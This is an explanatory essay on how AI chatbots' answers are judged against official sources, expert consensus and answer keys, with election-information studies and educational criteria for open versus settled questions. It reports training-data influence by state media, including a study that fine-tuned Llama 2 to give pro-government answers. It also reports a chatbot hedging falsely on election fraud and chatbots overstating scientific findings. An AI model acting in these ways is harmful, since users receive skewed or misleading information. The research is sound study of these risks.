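# Who should settle disputed factual and moral claims for AI systems, and whether official sources can be the standard

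## What it means to check an AI's answer against a source

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces written answers. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product built on a language model. People ask chatbots many questions on which experts, governments and other people disagree, and for each one somebody has to decide which answers count as correct. An official source is often the obvious place to look. It is a statement or record that a public body issues in its role, such as an election office's calendar, a statistics bureau's unemployment figure, a court's judgment or a health ministry's advice. Whether an official source can be the standard depends on the question and on how the public body reached its answer.

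*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026). Fewer use them for news, but the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that a third of people who get news from chatbots ask them to judge how reliable a news source is, so they already leave some of the checking to the chatbot.

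### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

An answer draws on the text the model was trained on, on pages the chatbot looks up, and on rules its developer has written.

The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. FineWeb, an open collection of English web pages for this purpose, holds more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model retains something like a set of tendencies, not pages it can consult later. It can easily reproduce a claim that thousands of pages repeat, but a claim from one obscure page may leave hardly any trace. Developers filter out junk beforehand, but the prediction step does not mark which sentences are true.

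Training text also stops at some date, so many chatbots can search the web. The software runs a search and adds passages from the results to the user's question, and the model writes its answer using both. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a chatbot give this year's deadline instead of the last election's if the search finds the right page and the model gives that page more weight than what it learned in training.

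The developer's rules enter mostly through further training, in which people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones the raters prefer. Developers also write down their aims. Since early 2024, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has trained its models on written character traits, one of which is to avoid "strong partisan stances" on complex issues. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a long document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Spec's "root" level rules hold in every conversation and rank above instructions from businesses that build on the model, which in turn rank above instructions from users.

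Sometimes the developer decides the answer. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, recounts a case from July 2025 in which someone asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered with misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". An AI system's arbiter is whoever has the last word on whether it treats a claim as true, false or open, and for this question that was Musk.

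### Grading an answer, and what medicine knows about it

To measure how often a chatbot is right, an evaluator usually writes a list of questions and an answer key. They put each question to the chatbot, and people, another language model, or both compare the replies with the key. Evaluators tend to call the percentage of replies that match the key "accuracy". The evaluator also needs a source for the key. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), for example, checked its key against the websites of US state and local election authorities.

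Medical researchers have checked results this way for decades, and their vocabulary is more careful. A company with a new, quick test for a disease has to compare its results with a reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such tests, defines the reference standard in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the "best available method" for telling whether a patient has the condition. It may be a single laboratory test, a fixed combination of tests, or a period of clinical follow-up. Which method counts as best depends on "opinion and practice" among doctors, laboratories and regulators.

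So a reference standard can be wrong. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test. One way around this is to have a panel of experts decide which patients had the condition.

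In the FDA's worked example, 220 people take both the new test and the reference standard. The reference standard classifies 51 of them as having the condition and 169 as not having it. The new test is positive for 44 of the 51, which gives a sensitivity (the share of ill people it catches) of 86.3%. It is negative for 168 of the 169, which gives a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) of 99.4%.

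The 51 are the people the reference standard classed as ill, which may differ from the people who were actually ill. An ill person whom both tests missed is among the 168 and counts as a success for the new test. If the new test caught an illness that the reference standard missed, that counts as a false alarm. According to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, when nobody can establish with certainty who has the condition, a study can show only how well the new test and the reference standard agree.

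When the comparison method is too weak to count as a reference standard, the FDA says researchers should report "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Researchers should likewise describe a chatbot's accuracy score as the rate at which its answers agreed with the answer key, because the score is about as reliable as the key.

Two of the FDA's other warnings also apply to testing chatbots. The first is against discarding unclear results. Chatbots often hedge or decline to answer. A chatbot that declines half the questions and gets the rest right scores 100% if the evaluator drops the refusals and 50% if they count as failures, so readers need to know which method was used. The second warning is against leaving out hard-to-diagnose patients, which makes a test look better than it will be in use. Answer keys probably tend to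 leave out hard questions too, because it is easiest to write a key for questions on which nobody disagrees. A high score on such a key is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles disputed questions.

### Where official sources come in

Official sources can enter at four places: the training data, retrieval, the answer key and the developer's rules.

For training data, the best measurements concern state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. This category is looser than official sources and includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT, but state media put governments' positions on the web in large volume. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state-media articles in the training dataset FineWeb and its multilingual companion. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur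 pages. By 2025, 93% of the English state-media pages came from outlets under government editorial control. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise in that share to independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether text like this changes what a model produces. They first matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection to media that the Chinese state coordinates. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then further trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

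The evidence on commercial chatbots is less direct. Nine raters, working blind, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. One would expect this result if state media had shaped the training data, but the comparison alone cannot rule out other causes. Either way, a government's views can get into a model without anyone at the developer deciding to trust that government.

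The effect is easier to isolate with retrieval, because the experimenter controls which pages the model receives. When Li and colleagues asked about territorial disputes and supplied articles from one country's state media, the answers moved toward that country's claims. The shift was strongest with English-language articles, which those outlets write for foreigners. Retrieval also brings in official pages that most users would want, such as the government sites that chatbots mostly cite on routine voting questions. A chatbot can then take its answer from the same state website that the evaluator uses to check it.

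An evaluator who copies an answer key from an official site chooses that site's answers as the standard and marks every departure from them as an error. Hardly anyone would object to this for a filing deadline. But if the key came from a defence ministry's account of its own conduct in a war, the same procedure would measure how closely the chatbot's answers match the ministry's account.

The developer's rules can set how far a model should defer, which means accepting a claim because of who made it, without judging the evidence. The version of the Model Spec quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* in February 2025 called for "significant viewpoints from reliable sources", which leaves much to whoever decides which sources are reliable. Under the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, the model should match its confidence to the evidence even where this is "in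 tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Some governments leave the developer less choice. China's regulations on generative AI require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes, so the state's position affects models there through the companies' legal duties.

### Factual, moral and mixed claims

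Much turns on what sort of claim is in dispute. Consider these questions:

- When does voter registration close in a given US state?
- Do vaccines cause autism?
- Is a given war a genocide?

The registration question and the vaccine question both ask for a factual claim, but what makes the answer true is very different. A registration deadline is the date an authorised body has set, so if that body lawfully moves the date, the correct answer changes too. No body can decide whether vaccines cause autism. A health agency can only report what the evidence shows, and it can do so well or badly.

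A moral claim is about what is right, wrong, fair or owed to someone. None of the three questions asks for a purely moral claim, but each is related to a moral question: whether it is fair to close registration weeks before an election, whether parents act wrongly if they refuse a vaccine for their child, and whether other countries must step in to stop a war. An election office's calendar settles when registration closes, but it doesn't help decide whether that deadline is fair.

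Answering the genocide question requires a mixed claim, one that both describes and judges. Someone who calls a war a genocide makes claims about killings and intentions that investigators can examine, and also condemns the war. Two people can agree on every event in the war and still disagree about whether to call it a genocide, and they may not be able to tell whether they differ over the facts, the definition or the condemnation. An evaluator who puts the question in an answer key has to take a position on all three or grade only the descriptive part of the reply.

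### Four tests for an arbiter

Companies, governments, experts, courts, crowds and ordinary citizens have all been candidates for arbiter. The same four tests apply to each of them.

Competence is the ability to answer a given kind of question correctly, and more often than the alternatives would. It is usually narrow. Few sources are more reliable than a county election clerk on the registration deadline, but the clerk has no special expertise in vaccines.

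Insulation protects a body's findings from people who would gain from a particular result. Outsiders can measure it, at least roughly. State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, sorts outlets into seven levels of state control based on their funding, their ownership and governance, and who controls the editing. Insulation can also disappear. In 2025 the database's compilers moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from the independent group to the controlled one.

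Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is different from the ability to decide correctly. Anthropic's constitution breaks it into questions of process (whether people widely recognise the method as fair), accountability (whether elections, courts or a free press can check the result) and transparency (whether it is done openly). Anthropic wrote these questions for judging attempts to gain or use power, but they seem to fit here because having the last word on what millions of people hear from a chatbot is a kind of power. A panel of excellent doctors whom nobody appointed may lack legitimacy despite its competence, and an elected parliament may well have the legitimacy to rule on a medical question without being competent to do so.

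The remaining test is whether people can find the arbiter's errors and get them corrected. Musk changed Grok's answer overnight, but outsiders cannot establish from a change made on the owner's say-so that the old answer was wrong or that the new one is better. People also need to look for errors where the arbiter and the AI agree. Some medical researchers recheck only the patients on whom a new test and the comparison method disagree. The FDA rejects this practice because both methods may be wrong about the patients on whom they agree, and those patients are never rechecked. Similarly, an evaluator who rechecks the answer key only when a chatbot contradicts it will fix some mistakes but miss those the key and the chatbot share.

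## Which claims count as settled and which as open

An evaluator can only write an answer key for questions that have an answer, so someone has to separate settled questions from open ones before choosing a source for the key. A claim is settled if an AI system may state it as true without presenting the opposite view as reasonable, and a question is open if the system should present more than one answer as reasonable. Schoolteachers have to make the same distinction before a lesson, and philosophers of education have argued since the 1970s about how they should make it.

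Much of that argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Michael Hand. In directive teaching, the teacher aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false. In nondirective teaching, the teacher wants pupils to understand the claim but avoids persuading them either way. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, objects that two teachers could behave identically and differ only in what they intended. Tillson prefers to look at what teachers do, such as whether they mark the opposite answer wrong in an exam. This version applies fairly easily to AI, because we can check whether a chatbot's answer asserts the claim outright and whether the evaluator's key counts the opposite answer as an error without knowing what the chatbot intends.

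### Four criteria

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people disagree about it. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) traces this criterion to the philosopher Charles Bailey, who in 1971 treated controversy as a "social fact" that can arise in any area of knowledge.

Robert Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion in 1981 as a replacement, under which a question is open only if people can hold more than one answer without going against reason. He used "reason" to mean the knowledge, standards and checking procedures that people have developed so far, so an open question can close over time. For example, people can no longer reasonably disagree on many points about the far side of the Moon, as they once could.

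Hand defended Dearden's criterion in 2008, arguing from the premise that education should above all equip students to think and act rationally, which means fitting their beliefs to the evidence. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree gives students the impression that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies a belief. Hand concludes that teachers should teach as settled whatever the evidence settles. Warnick and Smith reply that a maths teacher can set a problem and withhold the answer without anyone concluding that there isn't one.

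Tillson accepts their reply and defends the criterion on other grounds, for claims where being wrong is harmful. Suppose only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker with lung cancer asks his doctor why nobody told him, and the doctor says, "you never asked". Most people would think the doctor had done something wrong, and Tillson concludes that people who know such things have a duty to spread them. This argument seems to suit chatbots better than Hand's, because people mostly ask chatbots questions to get answers, not to practise their reasoning.

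Under the political criterion, a question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, don't imply an answer to it. Petrovic (2016) says in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* that he is one of those who have tried to defend this criterion. It rests on the idea that schools should not endorse a moral view if the state should not enforce it.

The remaining candidate for separating settled claims from open ones is expert consensus. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, argue that a question is open if the recognised experts in the relevant fields dispute it and it matters in students' lives. A chatbot's users choose their own questions, so for AI, whether a question is open depends almost entirely on whether experts dispute it.

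### Five questions

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political | Expert consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Open | Settled: Joe Biden | Arguably settled: Joe Biden | Settled: Joe Biden |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Open | Settled: no | Open, if read literally | Settled: no |
| Do humans cause climate change? | Open | Settled: yes | Open, if read literally | Settled: yes |
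| Do minimum wages cost jobs? | Open | Open | Open, if read literally | Open |
| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Open | Open on most readings | Open, if moral philosophers count as experts |

All five questions are open on the behavioural criterion. In April 2026, 63% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed Donald Trump's false claim that the 2020 election was stolen from him, according to The Star's *Trump's election fraud claims spread distrust before midterms, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026). Tillson notes that people worldwide have also not converged on the experts' view of global warming or of vaccines and autism. The criterion isn't much help in writing an answer key, because it puts Biden's victory in the same group as the morality of abortion.

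The political column looks odd because Hand formulated that criterion for moral questions. The values of a liberal democracy imply nothing about the causes of autism, so taken literally, the criterion leaves that question open, which presumably none of its defenders want. The election is different because a commitment to democracy plausibly includes accepting the lawfully certified winner. Many liberals treat the moral question about abortion as a private matter, even if they have firm views about the law, while others think a right to life or a right to control one's own body answers it.

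The epistemic criterion and expert consensus give the same result on the factual questions, as one would expect, since expert agreement is usually the best sign an outsider has that the evidence leaves only one reasonable answer. They can give different results when the experts are wrong or when people disagree about who the experts are. Moral philosophers have studied abortion for decades and still disagree, and many people wouldn't defer to them even if they all agreed.

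The minimum wage and abortion are open questions for different reasons. According to Anders and Shudak, Dearden distinguished four kinds of dispute: those where there is too little evidence, those where people weigh the same considerations differently, those where they disagree about which considerations are relevant, and those where they start from different worldviews. He thought each kind was harder to resolve than the one before.

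The minimum wage dispute is mostly about evidence. Economists disagree about how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates, if any, and the answer depends on how high it is compared with what local employers already pay. Better data could narrow the dispute. Most economists would expect a high enough minimum to eliminate some jobs, so an AI system could reasonably state that part of the answer as settled. The abortion dispute is closer to a clash of worldviews. People disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person, and it is hard to say what data would change their minds.

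### Objections and replies

The behavioural criterion is vulnerable to manufactured controversy, because anyone with a large enough audience can open a question by disputing the answer, and evidence may not settle it again. PolitiFact (2022) reported that roughly 70% of Republicans did not see Biden as the legitimate winner, and that multiple recounts and audits had changed little. Bertucio describes a 2014 case in which eighth-grade students in California had to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was made up for political and financial gain. The behavioural criterion would count this as a fair assignment because some people deny the Holocaust.

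It is also unclear how many people must disagree before a claim counts as open, a question Petrovic raises. Even the measured number depends on the poll. In June 2026, YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026) gave a noticeably lower figure than the Reuters/Ipsos poll two months earlier, which asked about a "stolen" election.

Disagreement is easy to observe, and using it as the criterion means nobody has to rule on who is being reasonable. AI researchers do use it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people on opposing sides rate AI answers, uses controversial issues picked by hand and mentions split survey responses as another way to find them. That seems fine for the study's purpose, because all its questions were about values. On factual questions, disagreement is better used as a warning that an answer needs care. Tillson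 thinks teachers should raise a false claim only to correct it, and only if pupils believe it or are likely to.

Under the epistemic criterion, somebody has to decide what reason permits. Dearden saw the problem and wondered whether the answer "just depend[s] on who is finally in a position to enforce his view". Bertucio thinks it does, at least for moral questions, because people argue about them from premises that no shared standard can compare. When teachers declare a moral question closed, they are therefore reporting the view of most teachers, or of the loudest. The epistemic criterion then becomes the behavioural one, applied to disagreement within a smaller group.

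Hand answers that people who reason carefully are not usually confused, and that in practice they have come to agree about much of what matters, even about which moral reasons are good. This is convincing for vaccines and slavery, but much less so where one side thinks a moral question is closed and the other doesn't. Hand argued in 2007 that there is no rationally defensible case against homosexuality, so teachers should teach that it is morally acceptable. Some of the US teachers studied by the education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy likewise wanted to teach same-sex marriage as a closed question. Bertucio observes that opponents see declaring such a question closed as another tactic in the dispute.

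Hand may well be right about homosexuality, but the criterion alone can't establish this, because the conclusion depends entirely on arguments about which reasons are defensible. Petrovic objects that Hand needs to explain where the standards of reason come from. In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) still defends the criterion against its critics.

The political criterion relies on liberal values, which are in dispute. The philosopher Christina Easton examines the policy of teaching "British values" in schools from two liberal positions. Comprehensive liberals would let the state promote ideals such as personal autonomy, while political liberals want it to rely only on principles that people with different ideals can share. The two groups could easily disagree about whether public values settle a given question.

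Public values also change. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which many people once considered a threat to the family and therefore to society. By this criterion, divorce would have been plainly wrong then, controversial for a period, and plainly acceptable now. Defenders can answer that "public values" means lasting principles such as equality and freedom rather than whatever most people currently approve of. That answers the divorce example, but people still disagree about what those principles require.

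Hand also objects that limits on what the state may enforce don't determine what a teacher should recommend. David Aldridge's teaching guide *Reading Task* illustrates this with healthy eating. The state shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools rightly encourage it. A chatbot that recommends vegetables isn't forcing anyone either. The political criterion is more convincing when a government wants to dictate the chatbot's answer, because the government would then be using state power.

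Expert consensus can be mistaken. Anders and Shudak mention the Copernican revolution and plate tectonics, where a small group correctly rejected what everyone supposedly knew. Tillson adds that Darwin may already have known that natural selection was true while other scientists were still divided. An AI system that followed the consensus of the day would not have reported it as true.

The reply is that outsiders couldn't have identified the correct minority at the time. Most minorities who reject a consensus are wrong, and a person who can't assess the evidence will usually do better deferring to the experts than picking a dissenter. Anders and Shudak also point out that experts, unlike governments, can't require anyone to agree with them. That offers some protection, but less if every popular chatbot repeats the same expert view.

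People can also mismeasure a consensus, because the result depends on who counts as an expert and whether the experts reached their views separately. Tillson compares separately reached agreement to checking a long sum, where a second person who gets the same total adds confidence if they did the calculation themselves. He concedes in a footnote that full independence is too much to ask, since climate scientists agree partly because they work together.

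*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) explains that chatbots probably give mainstream scientific answers most of the time because mainstream text dominates the internet in technical fields. A model's default answer therefore reflects how many pages support a claim more than how many experts do. The two should mostly agree on climate change, about which scientists have written a great deal, but they may differ on obscure topics, where a few bad pages can make up much of the available text.

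None of the criteria works alone, and Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks it is a mistake to look for one that fits every context. For factual questions, it probably works best to use the epistemic criterion as the standard and expert consensus as the main evidence of whether a claim meets it. This applies even when an official source contradicts the consensus, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did on vaccines and autism in 2025. The combination works much less well for moral questions, because people don't agree on who the experts are.

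### False balance and premature closure

False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), it often comes from good intentions, as journalists apply the habit of giving both sides, which suits opinions, to facts. The opposite error, premature closure, means presenting an open question as settled.

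Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports an early AI example of false balance, from a test in January 2024. More than 40 election officials and AI experts rated five language models' answers to 26 questions that voters might ask. When asked "Is there voter fraud in Georgia?", Anthropic's Claude answered that it had no definitive evidence either way and that the claims were "complex political issues". It added, "Reasonable people can disagree in good faith on these matters." That sentence nearly matches the wording of the epistemic criterion, although multiple official reviews had upheld Biden's win. The raters called the answer extremely harmful because it "legitimizes election denial".

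In fairness, the question was vague. Whether anyone ever votes illegally in Georgia is a different question from whether fraud changed the result in 2020. The same test included a user who worried that the 2020 election "was stolen" and asked for evidence to share with people who disagreed. This was the only question on which every reviewer found all five models accurate. So the models answered accurately when the user named the national claim, but Claude gave a both-sides answer to a vaguer version. The test is only of historical interest, because it covered just 130 answers from models that companies have long since replaced, and chatbots in 2026 refute election falsehoods much more directly.

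*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether chatbots drift into false balance when a user sounds doubtful. It put questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small, openly available models, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models switched to a both-sides answer. On climate change, strongly sceptical questions roughly tripled the use of wording that asserts the consensus in Meta's Llama but barely changed it in Mistral.

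Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths, however, got weaker under the same pressure. Over a five-turn conversation about climate change, its statements of fact weakened while its corrections of myths became firmer. A chatbot can evidently avoid false balance on one settled topic and be less reliable on another, so a test on climate questions alone is weak evidence of how it will handle vaccines.

The best evidence of premature closure concerns summaries of research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied whether chatbots drop the qualifiers from scientific findings, so that a result about one group of patients becomes a claim about patients in general. They analysed almost 5,000 summaries from ten models, and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports inaccurate conclusions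 in up to 73% of cases. The chatbots made findings look more settled than the researchers had, which is harder to notice than taking sides in a public controversy.

Chatbots' answers to health questions can have both problems. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that in February 2025, researchers put 250 questions, designed to draw out misinformation, to five chatbots. They checked the answers for false balance, among other things, and rated half of them problematic. The chatbots answered with confidence and few caveats, and refused only twice. Telling chatbots to hedge more, or to hedge less, would probably fix some of these answers and make others worse.

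Whether it does more harm to treat a settled question as open or an open question as settled depends on the question. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* recounts how measles vaccination fell for a sustained period, and outbreaks followed, after a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal later retracted the paper. The paper itself did much of the damage, so false balance can't explain all of it, but the episode gives an idea of the harm that can result when people treat a settled question as open. Tillson worries that even asking whether vaccines cause autism suggests a doubt that experts no longer have.

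Treating a question as settled too early does harm when the accepted answer turns out to be wrong, and the harm can last because people stop looking for alternatives. Many critics now cite the origin of COVID-19 as an example. With false balance, the user at least sees the correct answer next to the wrong one.

Whether to state an answer as settled depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the accepted answer is wrong, *B* the harm of treating a correct answer as one view among several, and *C* the harm of stating a wrong answer as settled. Stating the answer as settled has the lower expected harm when *p* × *C* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B* / (*B* + *C*). If *C* is nine times *B*, the developer should be more than 90% confident in an answer before treating it as settled.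 On whether vaccines cause autism, *B* is large and *p* is tiny, so the case for stating the answer plainly is very strong. The calculation can't be done for the morality of abortion, because people who disagree about it will also disagree about *p*.

An answer can fall between fully open and fully closed. Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive teaching", in which the teacher states the position they find most reasonable, gives the reasons, and invites students to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson worries that this gives students the same degree of confidence in everything. A teacher should be surer that dinosaurs existed than that an asteroid killed them, and students should be able to tell. A chatbot's answers should also show such differences in confidence. An answer key with only "right" and "wrong" can't record them, so an evaluator who wants to test for them must also grade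 how confident each answer sounds.

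## Where official sources define the fact

Until early 2026, Arizona planned to hold its primary election on August 4. The state then moved it to July 21, so August 4 stopped being the correct date, though nobody had made a mistake. The date of a primary is a fact made by decision, meaning it is true because an authorised body decided it. Registration deadlines, tax rates and speed limits are facts of the same kind.

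### Why matching the office is nearly the same as being right

An evaluator who copies a deadline from an election office's website into an answer key relies on a short argument:

1. A voting deadline is whatever date the authorised body has lawfully set.
2. The election office's website gives that date.
3. So an answer that matches the website is correct.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a statutory deadline is whatever the legislature sets. A legislature can choose an unfair or impractical deadline, but it can hardly be wrong about what the deadline is.

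The second premise depends on how well officials maintain the website. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US elections nonprofit States United, gives a reason to trust official sites. The office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so changes should appear there first, and no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for getting it right. The study acknowledges that state sites vary in quality and can contain errors.

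In the US, legislatures write most voting rules, courts sometimes strike them down, and election offices apply the rules that remain. An election office's website therefore usually lists deadlines that someone else set.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar position when he compared judges to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, so in one sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) explains that the scorer also has a duty to apply a scoring rule, so players can have good reasons to call a final ruling wrong. Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", which has no rule beyond the scorer's choice.

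Election offices apply rules set by law. If an office publishes October 15 as the deadline when the statute sets October 5, the deadline is still October 5. A court might later protect voters who relied on the wrong date, but that would be a new decision. An answer key copied from the office's page would count the lawful date as wrong.

### Where the website and the law come apart

The study by de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research organisation, includes several real cases. The researchers chose ten US states partly because their voting rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits, which makes it harder to say what the rules are.

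In some cases, models gave old rules that remain easy to find. Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file have a few days after the election to fix the problem. The previous law allowed five business days in elections that included a federal office. A temporary law covering 2024 to 2026 changed this to five calendar days, but five of the six models in the study still gave the older, longer period. Minnesota changed its law in 2024 to let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but models' answers often listed only registered Minnesota voters and notaries as eligible witnesses.

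Official websites can cause such errors. ISD advises election officials to look for outdated pages and PDFs, and for material from earlier elections that is still online. A chatbot that copies this material matches an official source but is wrong, so the evaluator needs to know when officials last updated a page as well as who published it.

Lawsuits cause a different problem, because a court can change a rule without changing its text. Pennsylvania voters are supposed to date the outer envelope of a mail ballot, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date can't disqualify an otherwise valid ballot. Every model in the study gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages tested. An evaluator who looked only at the statute might have marked those answers correct. While a case is on appeal, voters can't learn from any website which rule will apply on election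 day. The best answer is the current rule, with a note that it may change.

State and county pages can also disagree, since states and local clerks run US elections together. The evaluator has to find out which body has authority over the matter, because counting pages won't show which is right. That body may be the state for a registration deadline and the county for a polling place.

Even a current and accurate page can mislead if it leaves out what happens when someone doesn't follow a rule. Utah requires voters to write four digits from an identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained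 what happens if a voter leaves them out. A voter who reads only that the digits are required could easily conclude that a ballot without them won't be counted.

### How chatbots did on voting rules

ISD published its study in September 2026, using answers from June. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions that contained or hinted at a false or misleading claim. They asked six models every question in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses. All six models were the companies' free versions, with web search turned on.

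Before grading, the researchers wrote a full answer to every ordinary question. They checked these answers on official election sites and also read news reports about lawsuits and new legislation. A language model compared each response with these answers to flag possible problems, and seven analysts made the final judgments.

In English, 71% of answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, about 6% were outdated, and about 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Some answers from other models suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

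| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | down 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | down more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | down 10 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | down 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | down more than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | down more than 20 points |

The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the top two and the rest is probably too large to be chance. They also had to collect Meta's answers by hand, while they used the companies' developer interfaces for the other five models.

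Comparing states helps to separate errors caused by the models from errors caused by their sources. In Ohio, the best model got 83% of answers right and the worst 30%, so the information was evidently available. In Arizona, even the best model reached only 70%, and the range was much narrower. ISD suspects that current information about Arizona's rules was hard to find, which would mean the low scores there were partly due to what officials and others had published.

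In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. About two thirds of the drop came from omissions. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones but more often left out a deadline, an exception or a form of identification. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. When asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 42% of the time, 35 points less often than in English.

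Omissions are harder to grade than dates because a legislature sets the deadline, but no authorised body decides which exceptions a chatbot must mention for its answer to be complete. ISD made that decision after talking to current and former election officials about what voters ask. More than half of the 29% therefore depends on the researchers' judgment of what a voter needs. Their judgment seems reasonable, because they reserved this grade for answers that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip. Another evaluator could still judge omissions differently and get a noticeably different figure from the same answers.

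The models did much better on the leading questions. They refuted the misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1% and 2%. Gemini and Muse Spark were the most likely to hedge. All six were better at refuting specific stories about past fraud, which journalists have checked many times, than at refuting vaguer worries about voting machines or noncitizens.

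Some of the hedging may have been right. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. The study had two such questions for that state. One mentions illegal harvesting in a 2018 congressional race, which did happen and led the state to order a new election. The other asks how many more elections could have been affected without anyone knowing. A flat denial would be a poor answer to either. An election office can investigate what happened in those elections, but it can't decide what happened.

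On the ordinary questions, government sites made up 60% of the 9,757 sources the models cited. Citing more of them didn't clearly go with better answers. Government sites accounted for 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. That makes sense for facts made by decision, because a civic group that copies a deadline correctly gives voters the same date as the state. Whether a model cited anything at all mattered more, since only a third of the answers without citations were complete. On the leading questions, the models relied more on news media, which supplied 40% of citations.

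States United got a seemingly very different result for ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, it found no errors in 402 responses.

Most of the difference from ISD's 29% probably comes from the grading and the questions. States United counted an answer as inaccurate only if it contained a false statement, and recorded omissions separately. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, which would have lowered its score considerably under ISD's rules. States United's second round also covered only three states, and its questions were mostly simpler.

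The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because during the second round Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses contained nothing else, and so stated no deadline that could be wrong. ChatGPT's improvement is more informative, though the two rounds used different sets of questions.

States United cared most about whether the chatbot sent people to their state's election site. ChatGPT mentioned the site in 39.4% of its responses overall and in 88.2% of its responses about the nearest polling place, presumably because it didn't have the user's address. Referring people to the official site is sensible for any rule that may have changed since the model was trained, and it also lets users catch the chatbot's mistakes.

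### Choosing the sources in advance

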